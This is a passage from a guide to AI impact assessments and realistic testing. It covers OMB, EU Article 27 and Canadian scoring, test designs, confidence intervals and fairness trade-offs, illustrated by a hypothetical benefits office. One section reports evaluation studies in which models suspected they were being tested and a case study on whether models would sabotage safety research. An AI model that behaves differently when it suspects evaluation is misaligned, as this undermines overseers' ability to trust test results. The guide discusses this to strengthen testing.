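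FRA also found that organisations often rely heavily on human oversight to reduce risk, although oversight may not work if staff trust the output too much. The benefits office's forecast avoids this mistake by assuming that caseworkers investigate every application the model flags. To count a caseworker's approval as a safeguard, the office would need evidence that she rejects wrong flags more often than right ones. If she rejected 100 flags at random, she would spare about 65 people a needless investigation but miss about 35 errors, and the office could get the same result by investigating fewer people.

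OMB also asks agencies to consider the effects of not using AI. Without the model, the benefits office would continue to investigate 1,500 people a year needlessly and miss 1,100 errors, perhaps including some that disadvantage the applicant. This counts in the model's favour, but a clearer application form is another alternative to the current process and might prevent many of the errors. OMB requires only a comparison with existing processes, so the office would have to raise that option itself.

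Two other sources can help an office find harms it missed. OMB's list of risk factors includes deliberate manipulation and reuse for an unintended purpose. For example, applicants might learn which answers avoid a flag. ISO/IEC 42005:2025, an international standard with guidance on AI impact assessments, covers effects on individuals, groups and society, and both intended and foreseeable uses. One such foreseeable use is another agency asking for the scores to help select its own targets. The office could prohibit this in the assessment or, if it can't rule it out, write a harm entry for it.

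### Reassessment and costs

For the fourth part, OMB requires a schedule, as well as procedures for reassessment after a "significant modification". "We will review the system annually or as needed" is a weak entry because it doesn't define "as needed". OMB defines a significant modification as a change that alters the AI's impact so much that earlier evaluations, training or documentation become misleading. The change can be in the software or in how people use it. If the benefits office kept the same model but raised investigations from 2,000 to 4,000, its forecast would no longer hold, because the added investigations would cover applications that the model rates as less suspicious.

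A stronger entry would give a date for the next review and list the events that would bring it forward, such as a new model version, a different flagging threshold or a redesigned application form. It would also list the tests that staff must repeat. The evidence should include the contract clause that requires the provider to announce updates. Without such a clause, the provider could change the model and the office might not notice.

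OMB requires the fifth part to summarize direct costs and expected savings, "if any". Agencies are likely to claim savings in staff time, but the benefits office's investigators will carry out 2,000 investigations with or without the model, so it saves none of their time. Suppose the licence, training and monitoring cost $300,000 a year and the office finds 200 more errors, at $1,500 each. A strong entry would compare that figure with the average value of an error in past investigations, using the contract and payment records as evidence. Some errors will be underpayments, and correcting those will cost the office money. They are still worth finding, so the office should list them separately and not treat them as a loss.

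Direct costs don't include costs to applicants, such as taking a day off work to collect bank statements, which never appear in the office's budget. These belong in the harm entries, so the official who compares costs with benefits should read the direct costs and harm entries together.

### Independent review and risk acceptance

The sixth part must include the reviewer's comments. "Reviewed by the data team, no concerns" is weak because a reader can't tell what the team looked at. In a strong entry, the reviewer lists the documents she examined and each gap she found, and the office answers each point. She might write that nobody had tested the model on live renewals. The office could answer that it will run a second shadow test before launch, or that it will use the model only for first-time applications until it has run that test. Her original comments serve as the evidence because the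 office could easily soften them in a summary.

OMB requires only a signature for the last part. A signature alone is weak evidence of a decision, because the official can later deny having understood the risks. The benefits office could put a statement above the signature: "I accept that this system will lead to about 1,300 needless investigations a year, that the figure for renewals is an estimate, and that provisional payments are an untested safeguard." An official may hesitate to sign that, which is a good reason to include it. The statement should cite the harm entries and the reviewer's comments by date and version, so that any later changes to them are obvious.

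*A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, sets out five phases for carrying out an assessment and is mainly for public authorities. ECNL warns against treating the work as a checklist and says an assessment must inform the decision to deploy, "not merely justify" it afterwards. If the benefits office has already signed a five-year licence and trained its staff, the official can still refuse in theory to deploy the system, but few would. To avoid this, the Government of Canada has departments complete its assessment twice, at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes live. Departments publish the second version as the final result.

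### What the European assessment adds

Article 27 of the Artificial Intelligence Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The requirement does not apply to high-risk systems in critical infrastructure. The assessment has six elements, which the benefits office could fill in as follows.

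| Article 27 element | Benefits office's entry | Closest part in M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Process in which the deployer uses the system | Caseworkers see the flag and decide whether to open an investigation | Purpose |
| Period and frequency of use | Every working day from launch; about 770 applications a week | None |
| People and groups affected | All applicants and their households; in particular people without savings, and people who struggle with official forms | Potential impacts, less explicitly |
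| Specific risks of harm | Harm entries for delayed payment, loss of privacy, wrongful refusal and lack of remedy | Potential impacts |
| Human oversight | A trained caseworker records her own reason before she opens a case, and may reject the flag | None in the assessment; a separate duty |
| Measures if harm occurs, with governance and complaints | Provisional payment; a named contact for complaints; a manager who can switch the model off | Planned mitigation; appeals are a separate duty |

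The period and frequency of use are needed to convert an error rate into a number of people. A false positive rate of 3.4 per cent means 1,300 needless investigations at this office and 13,000 at one ten times the size. MediaLaws' *Pre-deployment Questionnaire* (2025) has fields for a system's exact start date, its end date or expected duration, and the exact number of uses per day, week or month, so an answer such as "regularly" would not be enough.

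The last element also requires more than its American counterpart. An agency can satisfy OMB's third part by describing how it will prevent harm, but a European deployer must also describe what it will do if harm occurs and how people can complain. For the benefits office, this means deciding before launch who can switch the model off and under what conditions. For example, it could suspend the flags if fewer than 500 in 2,000 investigations found an error, because caseworkers find errors at that rate without the model.

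In other respects Article 27 requires less. It doesn't mention costs, an independent reviewer, a signature or a comparison with the existing process, and it doesn't require the deployer to run its own tests. The deployer has to take account of the information that the provider supplies, but a provider can't know how many investigators the office has or how long an investigation delays a payment. Deployers may also rely on earlier assessments in similar cases, including the provider's. A benefits office that copied such an assessment without adding local figures might comply with the article, but its harm entries would be mostly guesswork.

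Once the assessment is complete, the deployer must notify the national market surveillance authority of the results and submit a filled-out template. The AI Office, a body within the European Commission, must supply the template but has so far issued only a draft. It published the draft on 16 November 2026, with an explanatory notice, and is accepting comments until 15 January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The draft follows the order of the six elements. The AI Office also invited deployers to test the draft on their own systems, and plans an online version once the template is final. Deployers will then have to use it.

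The duty starts on 2 December 2027, so the AI Office still has most of a year to finish. FRA contributed to the draft and had earlier called for clear guidance on these assessments. A deployer that wants to start now can organise its file by the six elements, which are already law, and move the answers into the final form later.

DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a 64-page form from a Catalan website for data protection officers, is for deployers that want to combine a fundamental rights impact assessment with a data protection impact assessment. It begins with a shared description of the project, the data, the AI system and the organisations involved. The deployer then decides separately whether it needs each assessment.

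### How Canada turns answers into an impact level

Canadian officials answer many of the same questions in the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, but their answers also earn points. The Government of Canada currently allots them as follows:

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
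| Total risk | 65 | 169 |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| De-risking and mitigation measures | 37 | 67 |
| Total mitigation | 41 | 77 |

The calculation has three steps:

1. Add the points from the risk questions. This is the raw impact score.
2. Add the points from the mitigation questions. If they come to at least 80 per cent of the maximum, which means 62 of the 77 points, deduct 15 per cent from the raw score. Otherwise deduct nothing.
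3. Express the result as a percentage of 169. Up to 25 per cent is Level I (little or no impact), 26 to 50 is Level II (moderate), 51 to 75 is Level III (high) and anything above that is Level IV (very high).

Suppose the benefits office is a Canadian department and its model scores 90 points for risk. That is 53 per cent of the maximum, which puts the model at Level III. If the office earns 62 points for mitigation, the score drops by 15 per cent to 76.5, or 45 per cent of the maximum, and the model moves down to Level II. With 61 points, it would stay at Level III. The model might lead to 1,300 needless investigations in either case. The office would still need an outside peer reviewer at Level II, but other requirements, such as how much people must be involved in decisions, can be lighter at a lower level.

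The deciding point could have come from a privacy measure that did nothing to shorten anyone's wait for a payment. The office could consult nobody and still qualify for the discount, because consultation is worth ten points and the other measures are worth up to 67. A score of 61 or lower earns no discount, and points above 62 don't increase it.

The discount changes the level only for the minority of raw scores that are slightly above a boundary, at roughly 44 to 49, 86 to 99 or 129 to 149 points. A department with 70 risk points stays at Level II whether it has every safeguard on the list or none. The scoring therefore gives departments almost no reason to collect mitigation points unless they are near a boundary, although the others may have just as many people to protect.

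World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* explains that the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat sets the points for each question by judging its significance relative to the others. The weights are therefore policy judgements, not measurements of harm. Data questions can add up to 55 points, slightly more than the 52 for impact. A system with the maximum score for both impact and decision, but no points in the other areas, would have 60 points, or 36 per cent, and would be at Level II. A real system is unlikely to score this way, but the example shows how far low scores in other areas can offset a severe effect on people.

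Missing knowledge can also lower the score. The Government of Canada tells officials who don't know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for safeguards it can't confirm. But it can understate risk, since an official who doesn't know whether a harm is reversible records it as the least risky case. The department can correct such answers in the second assessment, just before launch. A reviewer should ask which ones were still unknown at that point.

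The score is still useful for its main purpose, deciding how much scrutiny a system needs, because a department can calculate it early and with little effort, everyone uses the same scale, and the public can see the answers. But an official can't tell from the score whether the benefits office's model is acceptable. The harm entries are a better guide to that.

A real example is close to the benefits office's case. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning tool that helps manage a claims workload give a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. The current score is also 30, so the mitigation points did not lower it. The tool was at Level I, the lowest level, which meant no peer review and no notice to clients, so the department had nothing to gain from more mitigation points. The score may not be comparable with one from today's questionnaire,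 because the department used an earlier version and the Government of Canada has changed the questions over time. One older version had 51 questions on risk and 34 on mitigation.

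## Choosing tests that resemble real use

The benefits office has tested its model on live first-time applications, but it has tested renewals using only closed files. OMB doesn't prescribe a test method, so each agency has to decide how realistic a test must be before it can rely on the result.

### Seven designs, from least to most realistic

| Design | Claim it can support | Claim it can't support | Cost and risk to people |
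|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor benchmark | The model works on cases the vendor chose | It will work on this office's applications | Very cheap; no direct risk |
| Held-out historical data | The model predicts past outcomes that it didn't see in training | It finds errors that staff missed | Cheap; some privacy risk |
| Data from the deploying site | The model works on this office's past applications | It will work under current conditions, with staff using it | Weeks of preparing records; some privacy risk |
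| Simulation | The model copes with particular rare or dangerous cases | It makes few errors in ordinary use | Staff time; no risk to the public |
| Shadow mode | The model makes fewer errors than staff on current cases | Decisions will improve once staff see its output | Expensive, and checking the cases can burden people |
| Staged pilot | The whole process works on a small scale | The model caused any improvement | Wrong flags affect real people, though few of them |
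| Randomised comparison | Using the model changes outcomes, and by how much | It will have the same effect elsewhere or in later years | Usually the highest cost; wrong flags affect real people |

A vendor benchmark is a set of test cases that the provider chose and scored. It can help the benefits office rule out a weak product, but a good score means little if the provider also trained the model on those cases. OMB warns that such a model can learn accidental patterns that make it look more accurate in tests than it is in real use.

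Held-out historical data are old cases that the developer kept out of training. They make a fairer test, but errors that went undetected in those cases can make a good model look worse than it is. Caseworkers find an error in 25 per cent of their investigations. Suppose the model picks 2,000 applications from a past year and 700 of them contain an error, as in the office's forecast. If caseworkers found only 400 of those errors at the time, the files show nothing wrong in the other 300 applications because nobody investigated them. The model then appears to have a success rate of 20 per cent, lower than the caseworkers' rate, although its true rate is 35 per cent.

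Tests on old files can also overstate a model's accuracy. If a file contains a request for bank statements that a caseworker sent after she became suspicious, the model can use the request to "predict" the error. Testers should remove everything the office didn't know when the model would have scored the application. They should also test on files from a later year than the training data, since in real use the model will score applications that arrive after it was trained.

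Data from the deploying site can have the same faults, but they show whether a model trained elsewhere works with local forms, rules and applicants. For example, a model trained in a city where most applicants rent may flag farmers with irregular incomes far too often.

Simulation uses invented cases or staged exercises. The benefits office could write fifty applications from people in unusual circumstances, such as a woman who has left a violent partner and can't give a fixed address, and see how many the model flags. Fifty real applications like these might take a year to arrive. However, the office can't learn how common these cases are this way, and its staff will only invent circumstances they think of.

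A shadow-mode test can harm people even though nobody acts on the model's output. To get ground truth, the benefits office had its investigators check all 2,000 applications in full, as many as they normally check in a year. Caseworkers had picked only 212 of these for investigation, so the test put an extra 1,748 people with nothing wrong in their applications through one. The office expects the model to prevent 200 such investigations a year, so it will take more than eight years to prevent as many as the test caused.

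To compare the model with the caseworkers, the office needs to investigate only the applications that at least one of them flagged, of which there are at most 377. If neither flagged an application, both were right or both were wrong, so it can't affect which of them did better. The office could then check a random sample of the rest to estimate how many errors both had missed. It could also begin with records it already holds and ask for bank statements only if those records leave doubt.

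In a staged pilot, staff act on the model's output, but only in a limited setting, such as one branch or one type of application. The office expands the pilot if the results are good enough. Because the model can now harm people, the law may attach conditions to the pilot. Suppose the share of investigations that find an error rises from 25 to 35 per cent in the pilot branch. The model may have caused the increase, but the office may also have redesigned its application form that spring or chosen its best-run branch for the pilot.

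A randomised comparison removes most of this doubt. The office chooses some caseworkers at random to see the flags while the others work as before, and compares how many errors each group finds, how many needless investigations it opens and how long its payments are delayed. The office could instead randomise the applications, which usually gives a more precise result for the same number of cases. But a caseworker who sees flags on half her applications may start to imitate the model on the other half, and the difference between the two halves would understate the model's effect.

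### Comparator, ground truth and pass marks

The fairest comparison is with the existing process, applied to the same cases in the same weeks. Even then, the number of flags can distort the comparison, because a process that flags fewer people will usually flag fewer of them wrongly. In the shadow test, the model flagged fewer applications than the caseworkers (165 against 212) but caught more errors (70 against 60), so it did better on both wrong flags and missed errors. If it had caught only 50, the office would have had to adjust the flagging threshold until both flagged the same number, or decide how many missed errors it would accept to spare one person a needless investigation.

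A simple rule is a useful second comparator. Suppose the office could find 680 errors a year by flagging every application in which the declared income had changed by more than a fifth. The model finds 700, so the office would be paying $300,000 a year to find 20 extra errors worth about $30,000.

The office should check the ground truth as carefully as the model's output. The investigators shouldn't know which applications the model flagged, because they may search those more thoroughly and so find more in them. Two investigators should check some of the same files independently. If they disagree about one file in ten, a difference of one percentage point between the model and the caseworkers may mean very little. The office should also wait for appeals, since a tribunal may overturn some findings months later. In hiring, part of the ground truth is never available, because an employer can't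 observe how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

The shadow test measured the model alone, but in use a caseworker will see each flag and decide how to respond. If caseworkers investigated every application that either they or the model had flagged, up to 247 of the 1,900 people with nothing wrong (13 per cent) would have faced an investigation. If they investigated only applications that both had flagged, that rate would be at most 5 per cent, but they would catch at most 60 of the 100 errors. The office can therefore claim that the model wrongly flags fewer people than its caseworkers do, but not yet that fewer people will face a needless investigation. To support the second claim, it would have to give caseworkers the same files with and without flags, or run a pilot or a randomised comparison.

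The office should write down its pass marks, with a date, before it sees any results. For instance, it could commit to deploying the model only if the model wrongly flags no more than 6 per cent of problem-free applications and catches at least 60 per cent of errors. OMB sets no such figures. Without pass marks set in advance, an office whose model wrongly flags 9 per cent can persuade itself that anything under 10 was always acceptable.

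The office can also inflate its test results by accident. If it tries twenty flagging thresholds on the same 2,000 applications and reports the best result, that result will be partly due to luck. A safer method is to choose the threshold using half of the applications and measure the error rates on the other half, provided each half is large enough.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record systems, provides a model that warns staff about patients who may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of hospitals were already using it when Wong and colleagues (2021) published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. The study compared the model's scores with a clinical definition of sepsis across 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, which used the model.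 Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays.

Epic had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong and colleagues got 0.63. This measure is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it, so guessing would get 0.5. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 hospital stays, of which only 12 per cent involved sepsis, and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67 per cent. It identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, but staff would have had to deal with many false alarms to find them.

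Timing may explain part of the gap. Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the model on about 77,000 patients at the same hospital. It ranked patients correctly 87 per cent of the time using scores from the whole stay. That fell to 62 per cent using only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53 per cent using only scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture, after which a warning is of little use. The model seems to have picked up signs that doctors were already worried, much as the benefits model might learn from a caseworker's request for bank statements.

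Epic objected that Wong and colleagues hadn't tuned the model to the hospital, which Epic said customers should do before using it. That is a reasonable criticism of a study at one hospital, but it implies that customers shouldn't expect the advertised figures without tuning the model locally. Epic released a second version in 2022. According to Ross (2022), in the health news site STAT, Epic changed the definition of sepsis, made the model less dependent on antibiotic orders and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients before using it. The 2021 figures don't describe that version, so a hospital that installs it needs a new test.

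### Face recognition outside the studio

In face recognition, much of the drop in accuracy between tests and real use comes from worse photographs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs large tests of face recognition algorithms, many on police mugshots, for which people face the camera in good light. *How Accurate are Facial Recognition Systems – and Why Does It Matter?* (Crumpler, 2020) cites NIST results in which one leading algorithm's error rate rose from 0.1 per cent on good mugshots to 9.3 per cent on photographs taken "in the wild". In NIST's 2017 test on video, the best algorithm identified 94.4 per cent of passengers at a boarding gate, while at a sports venue the leading algorithms identified between 36 and 87 per cent of people, depending on the position of the camera.

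Algorithms have improved a lot since then, and some later tests took place in the street. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, published a test of the live system used by two police forces. It put volunteers' photographs on a watchlist and had them walk past police cameras among ordinary passers-by. Because the testers knew exactly whom the system should recognise, they could measure its accuracy with little burden on the public. The results were far better than those from the sports venue but still far worse than those from a mugshot test. At the police's usual setting, the system identified 89 per cent of the volunteers, and with a watchlist of 10,000 faces it wrongly matched about one passer-by in 6,000.

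Error rates depend on the algorithm's setting as well as the camera. In December 2025 the British government published another test by the laboratory, of the algorithm police use to search stored photographs. At a permissive setting, the rate of false matches was 0.04 per cent for white people, 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people. A police force that tests at a strict setting and then relaxes it to get more leads no longer knows its error rates. An agency whose officers photograph people in the street, as US immigration officers do with the Mobile Fortify app, also cannot take its error rates from a mugshot benchmark.

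### Testing a product from the outside

The benefits office can't inspect the provider's model, but it can test it using methods such as the two OMB suggests, querying the service or sending evaluation data to the vendor. Querying is usually better, because the office tests the product it will use and the provider never sees the correct answers. The office can also send pairs of applications that are identical except for one field. If changing only the postcode moves an application from unflagged to flagged, the office has found a possible source of discrimination. It can send the same batch again a month later to find out whether the provider has changed the model without saying so. It can't learn from these tests why the model behaves as it does, or how it would treat a kind of application that nobody thought to send.

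If the vendor has to run the test, the office should send the applications without the investigators' findings, ask for an output for each one, and calculate the error rates itself. A summary from the vendor would be little better than its benchmark. The office should also keep some applications back for a later test, since the vendor could train the next version on any it receives. The applications contain personal data, so with either method the office needs a contract that prevents the vendor from keeping or reusing them.

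Interviews can fill some of the remaining gaps. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, present a framework for outside assessors that covers both a system's results and the process that produced them. It includes questions for everyone from managers to the people the system affects, and a scale for rating the answers and documents against good practice. They tried it on two systems, including one that a public agency uses to allocate housing assistance, and interviewed six experts. They call the evidence early, and don't try to show that a better process causes better results. Still, a provider's engineer can tell the benefits office in five minutes whether the training data counted uninvestigated applications as error-free, which the office might never work out from the model's scores.

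### What the 2026 purchasing clause adds

Agencies that buy large language models (LLMs) now get some help with testing from a standard contract clause. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the federal government's purchasing, issued the clause, effective 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) quotes its main provision on testing: the government "reserves the right to conduct automated assessments of the LLM". The assessments can cover bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors that the government chooses. The government can also suspend use of the model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor had fixed a problem.

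The law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) that the clause overrides conflicting terms of service. This should help with testing, because a vendor could otherwise forbid it in those terms. Contractors must also supply guidance, documentation and technical capability where compliance depends on how the agency sets up the model.

The clause is less helpful on changes to the model. The contractor has seven calendar days to report a material change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes the outputs less accurate. An office as busy as the benefits office would handle about 770 applications in that time. The contractor is also likely to be the first to judge whether a change is material, so an agency still has good reason to repeat its own tests.

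Some of the criteria are hard to test. In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports checks for bias but objects that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. An agency can't set a pass mark in advance for a quality it hasn't defined. Contractors must also provide, on request, documentation and testing methods tied to "unbiased AI principles", although GSA has cut the list of those principles from the clause.

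*GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that the earlier June draft went further, providing for unannounced assessments with the government's own undisclosed benchmarks. If an agency keeps its test cases secret, a vendor likewise can't train a model on them.

The clause wouldn't help the benefits office, because its model scores applications and isn't a language model. GSA applies the clause to chatbots, AI agents, document tools and similar products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. For older contracts, the contracting officer decides whether to add it. The benefits office would have to negotiate its own rights to test the model, receive notice of changes and suspend use.

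### Language models and tests they may recognise

Suppose the benefits office also buys a language model to summarise applicants' letters for caseworkers. The office should test the exact combination of model version, prompt (the written instructions it gives the model), settings, and tools, such as a search of past files, that it will use. It should also rerun a fixed set of letters whenever any part changes. Adding "be brief" to the prompt, for example, may cause the model to leave out an applicant's explanation of a gap in her income. The office should submit each letter several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. If the model omits the explanation in one out of five summaries, a single test has a four in five chance of missing the problem.

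A less familiar problem is that some models show signs of suspecting that they are being tested. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96 per cent of cases in one of its tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, often by giving it an opportunity to misbehave.

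In about 29 per cent of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests, an earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered whether it was being tested, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The share was higher in scenarios about resisting shutdown or working with high autonomy. The two percentages come from different tests, so they don't measure a trend.

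A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave exactly as it would have otherwise. Testers can't easily find out whether it does, because they can't always see the suspicion. Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model showed significant rates of evaluation awareness, which it did not always put into words. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, gave four models simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research. They also tested whether the models could distinguish these scenarios from real use, so that readers could judge how far to trust the main result.

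A model that misbehaves in a test has shown that it can misbehave, whatever it suspected at the time, but good behaviour is weaker evidence because the model may have behaved well only because it suspected a test. Suspicion affects accuracy results less than results about conduct, since it can't by itself give a model a skill. A model that summarises 1,000 letters correctly has shown that it can do so, but not that it will take the same care in daily use.

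The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that pre-deployment evaluation can't remain the main means of controlling such models, and that control must depend more on staged deployment and live monitoring. The Institute is discussing systems far more autonomous than a letter summariser, but the benefits office can apply the idea cheaply. In shadow mode, the model receives real letters through the normal system, with nothing to mark them as a test. After launch, staff can check a random sample of summaries each month by the same method. If the model omits important facts in 2 per cent of the test letters and 6 per cent of the live ones, the office should use the 6 per cent figure in its impact assessment and find out what changed.

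## How much testing is enough

No matter how realistic a test is, a reviewer has to work out how far off its result could be and whether an error of that size would change the decision.

### Calculating a confidence interval

In the shadow test, the model wrongly flagged 95 of 1,900 clean applications, meaning those with nothing wrong in them. The usual formula for a 95 per cent confidence interval around such a share is:

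p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the measured share (0.05) and n is the number of cases (1,900). The square root, which statisticians call the standard error, is 0.005, or half a percentage point. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives about one percentage point in each direction, so the interval is 4 to 6 per cent. If the office repeated the test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true rate.

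Because n is inside the square root, the office must sample four times as many applications to halve the width of the interval. The total number of applications it receives hardly matters, so a random sample of 1,900 is about as informative for an office with four million applications a year as for one with 40,000. But the interval only accounts for chance in which applications were sampled. If the investigators misjudged some files, the true rate can lie well outside it.

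A cautious office applies its pass mark to the unfavourable end of the interval. With a limit of 6 per cent, the model just passes. If it had wrongly flagged 105 clean applications, the measured rate would have been 5.5 per cent, but the interval would have reached 6.6 per cent, so the office couldn't have been confident that the model met the limit.

Comparing the model with the caseworkers needs a different formula because both assessed the same applications. The standard error of the difference is roughly √d / n, where d is the number of clean applications that only one of them flagged. In this test d is at most 247, so the three-point difference has an interval of 1.4 to 4.6 points at worst, which is too far from zero for luck to be a plausible explanation of the model's lead.

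### Error rates in smaller groups

An overall rate can hide a large difference between groups. Suppose that the office's 1,300 wrong flags a year divide as follows.

| Per year | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 32,000 | 8,000 |
| Faulty applications (4%) | 1,280 | 320 |
| Clean applications | 30,720 | 7,680 |
| Clean applications wrongly flagged | 900 | 400 |
| False positive rate | 2.9% | 5.2% |

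Errors are equally common in both groups, so they can't explain the gap of 2.3 percentage points. At group A's rate, the model would wrongly flag 225 people in group B instead of 400.

The office doesn't know these figures before it tests. Suppose it tests 1,000 applications in the usual proportions, which gives 768 clean ones from group A and 192 from group B, and the test happens to reproduce the true rates. The standard error of the gap combines the uncertainty of both groups:

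√(0.0293 × 0.9707 / 768 + 0.0521 × 0.9479 / 192) ≈ 0.0172

The interval is then 2.28 ± 3.36 points, or about -1.1 to 5.6. It includes zero, so the office could truthfully write that it found "no statistically significant difference". But it also includes a gap more than twice as large as the real one. With 10,000 applications and the same rates, the interval would be about 1.2 to 3.3 points, and the difference would be statistically significant.

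A reviewer should therefore ask about the test's power, its chance of detecting a gap of a given size. The test on 1,000 applications had only about a one in four chance of finding this gap. For an 80 per cent chance, the office would need roughly 4,500 applications. About 2,500 would be enough if it drew half of them from group B, because the small number of people in that group causes most of the uncertainty. The office would then have to weight the groups by their real sizes when calculating an overall rate.

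Investigators can count wrong flags by checking only the flagged applications, which would be about 500 in a test of 10,000. The office can estimate the number of clean applications in each group from the group's size, because a small error in the estimated number of faulty ones barely changes the result.

Some groups are too small for a statistical test to reliably detect unequal treatment. If a system rejects half of all applicants, a group of four can't produce a significant result at the usual 5 per cent level even if the system rejects all four, because that would happen by chance 6.25 per cent of the time. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates this limit for groups of different sizes. In simulations for *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a test detected the same artificial gap in about 9 per cent of runs when the group had five members and in 95 per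 cent when it had 120.

The paper recommends reporting the raw gap, its interval, the group's size and the test's power. It also recommends treating a gap as unresolved if the test couldn't confirm it. For very small groups, it suggests looking at how the system makes decisions and which features it uses. For example, the benefits office could check whether the model penalises a kind of address common in one small community.

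In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) use synthetic data to study audits of medical risk models. They point out that a clean audit can mean that there is no disparity, that the group was too small, or that the audit examined the wrong features, and that the printed result looks the same in each case. In one experiment, a diagnostic that examined the wrong features recovered none of 48 cases in which the model caused a disparity, and it gave no sign that it had failed.

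### Errors in the files that nobody opens

Once the model is in use, investigators will normally open only the files it flags. After a year the office would know that 700 of 2,000 investigations had found an error, but not how many of the other 38,000 applications contained one. The model could stop flagging a whole type of error without much change in the office's figures.

The remedy is to check some unflagged files at random. Suppose staff check 500 and find errors in 12, or 2.4 per cent. That implies about 912 missed errors in the 38,000 unflagged files, so the model caught about 700 of 1,612 errors, or 43 per cent.

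With only 12 errors, the simple formula for the interval is unreliable. Wilson's formula copes better with small counts:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

It gives an error rate of 1.4 to 4.1 per cent among unflagged files, or about 520 to 1,580 missed errors. The model caught 700 errors, so its catch rate is between about 31 and 57 per cent. If the office checked 2,000 unflagged files and found errors at the same rate, that range would narrow to about 37 to 50 per cent, but fully investigating each file would take the investigators the whole year.

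If the model misses 1,580 errors, there are about 2,280 in total, of which the model catches 31 per cent and the caseworkers catch 500, or 22 per cent. The office believes that its caseworkers also catch 31 per cent, but that figure assumes a total of only 1,600 errors, so it can't be compared with the model's. Both catch rates are uncertain, but the office can be more confident that the model finds more errors than its caseworkers do.

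A check of 500 files is too small to compare the groups. About 100 of the files would come from group B, and perhaps two or three of those would contain an error. The office should say that it doesn't know whether the model misses more errors in that group.

### Why fairness measures can conflict

So far the office has compared groups by their false positive rates. It could instead compare how often a flag turns out to be right, what share of errors the model catches, or what share of applicants it flags. If the groups have different base rates, meaning that errors are more common in one than in another, the model usually can't have equal results across groups on all four measures.

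Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, sets out the relationship in one equation. In slightly different notation, it is:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × c

Here p is the base rate, v is the share of flags that are right and c is the share of errors caught. For the benefits office as a whole, p is 0.04, v is 0.35 and c is 0.4375, which gives a false positive rate of 3.4 per cent. If two groups have the same v and c but a different p, their false positive rates must differ.

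Suppose that errors are twice as common among self-employed applicants as among employees, because their incomes are harder to report.

| Per 10,000 applications | Employees | Self-employed |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty applications | 400 | 800 |
| Applications flagged | 500 | 1,000 |
| Flags that are right | 175 (35%) | 350 (35%) |
| Share of errors caught | 44% | 44% |
| Clean applications wrongly flagged | 325 of 9,600 (3.4%) | 650 of 9,200 (7.1%) |

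Flags are equally likely to be right for both groups, and the model catches the same share of each group's errors. Yet a self-employed person with a correct application is twice as likely to face a needless investigation. To lower the false positive rate for the self-employed to 3.4 per cent, the office would have to accept catching only 21 per cent of their errors, raise the share of flags on them that are right to 53 per cent, or partly do both.

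The best-known dispute of this kind, recounted in *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026), concerned COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants in US courts on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool labelled Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate regardless of race.

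Both were right about the measure they had chosen. In the data that Chouldechova analysed, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. The false positive rate was 45 per cent for Black defendants and 23 per cent for white defendants, and the tool missed 28 and 48 per cent, respectively, of those who reoffended. In the equation, these figures imply that high-risk labels were right at nearly equal rates, about 62 per cent of the time for Black defendants and 59 per cent for white defendants.

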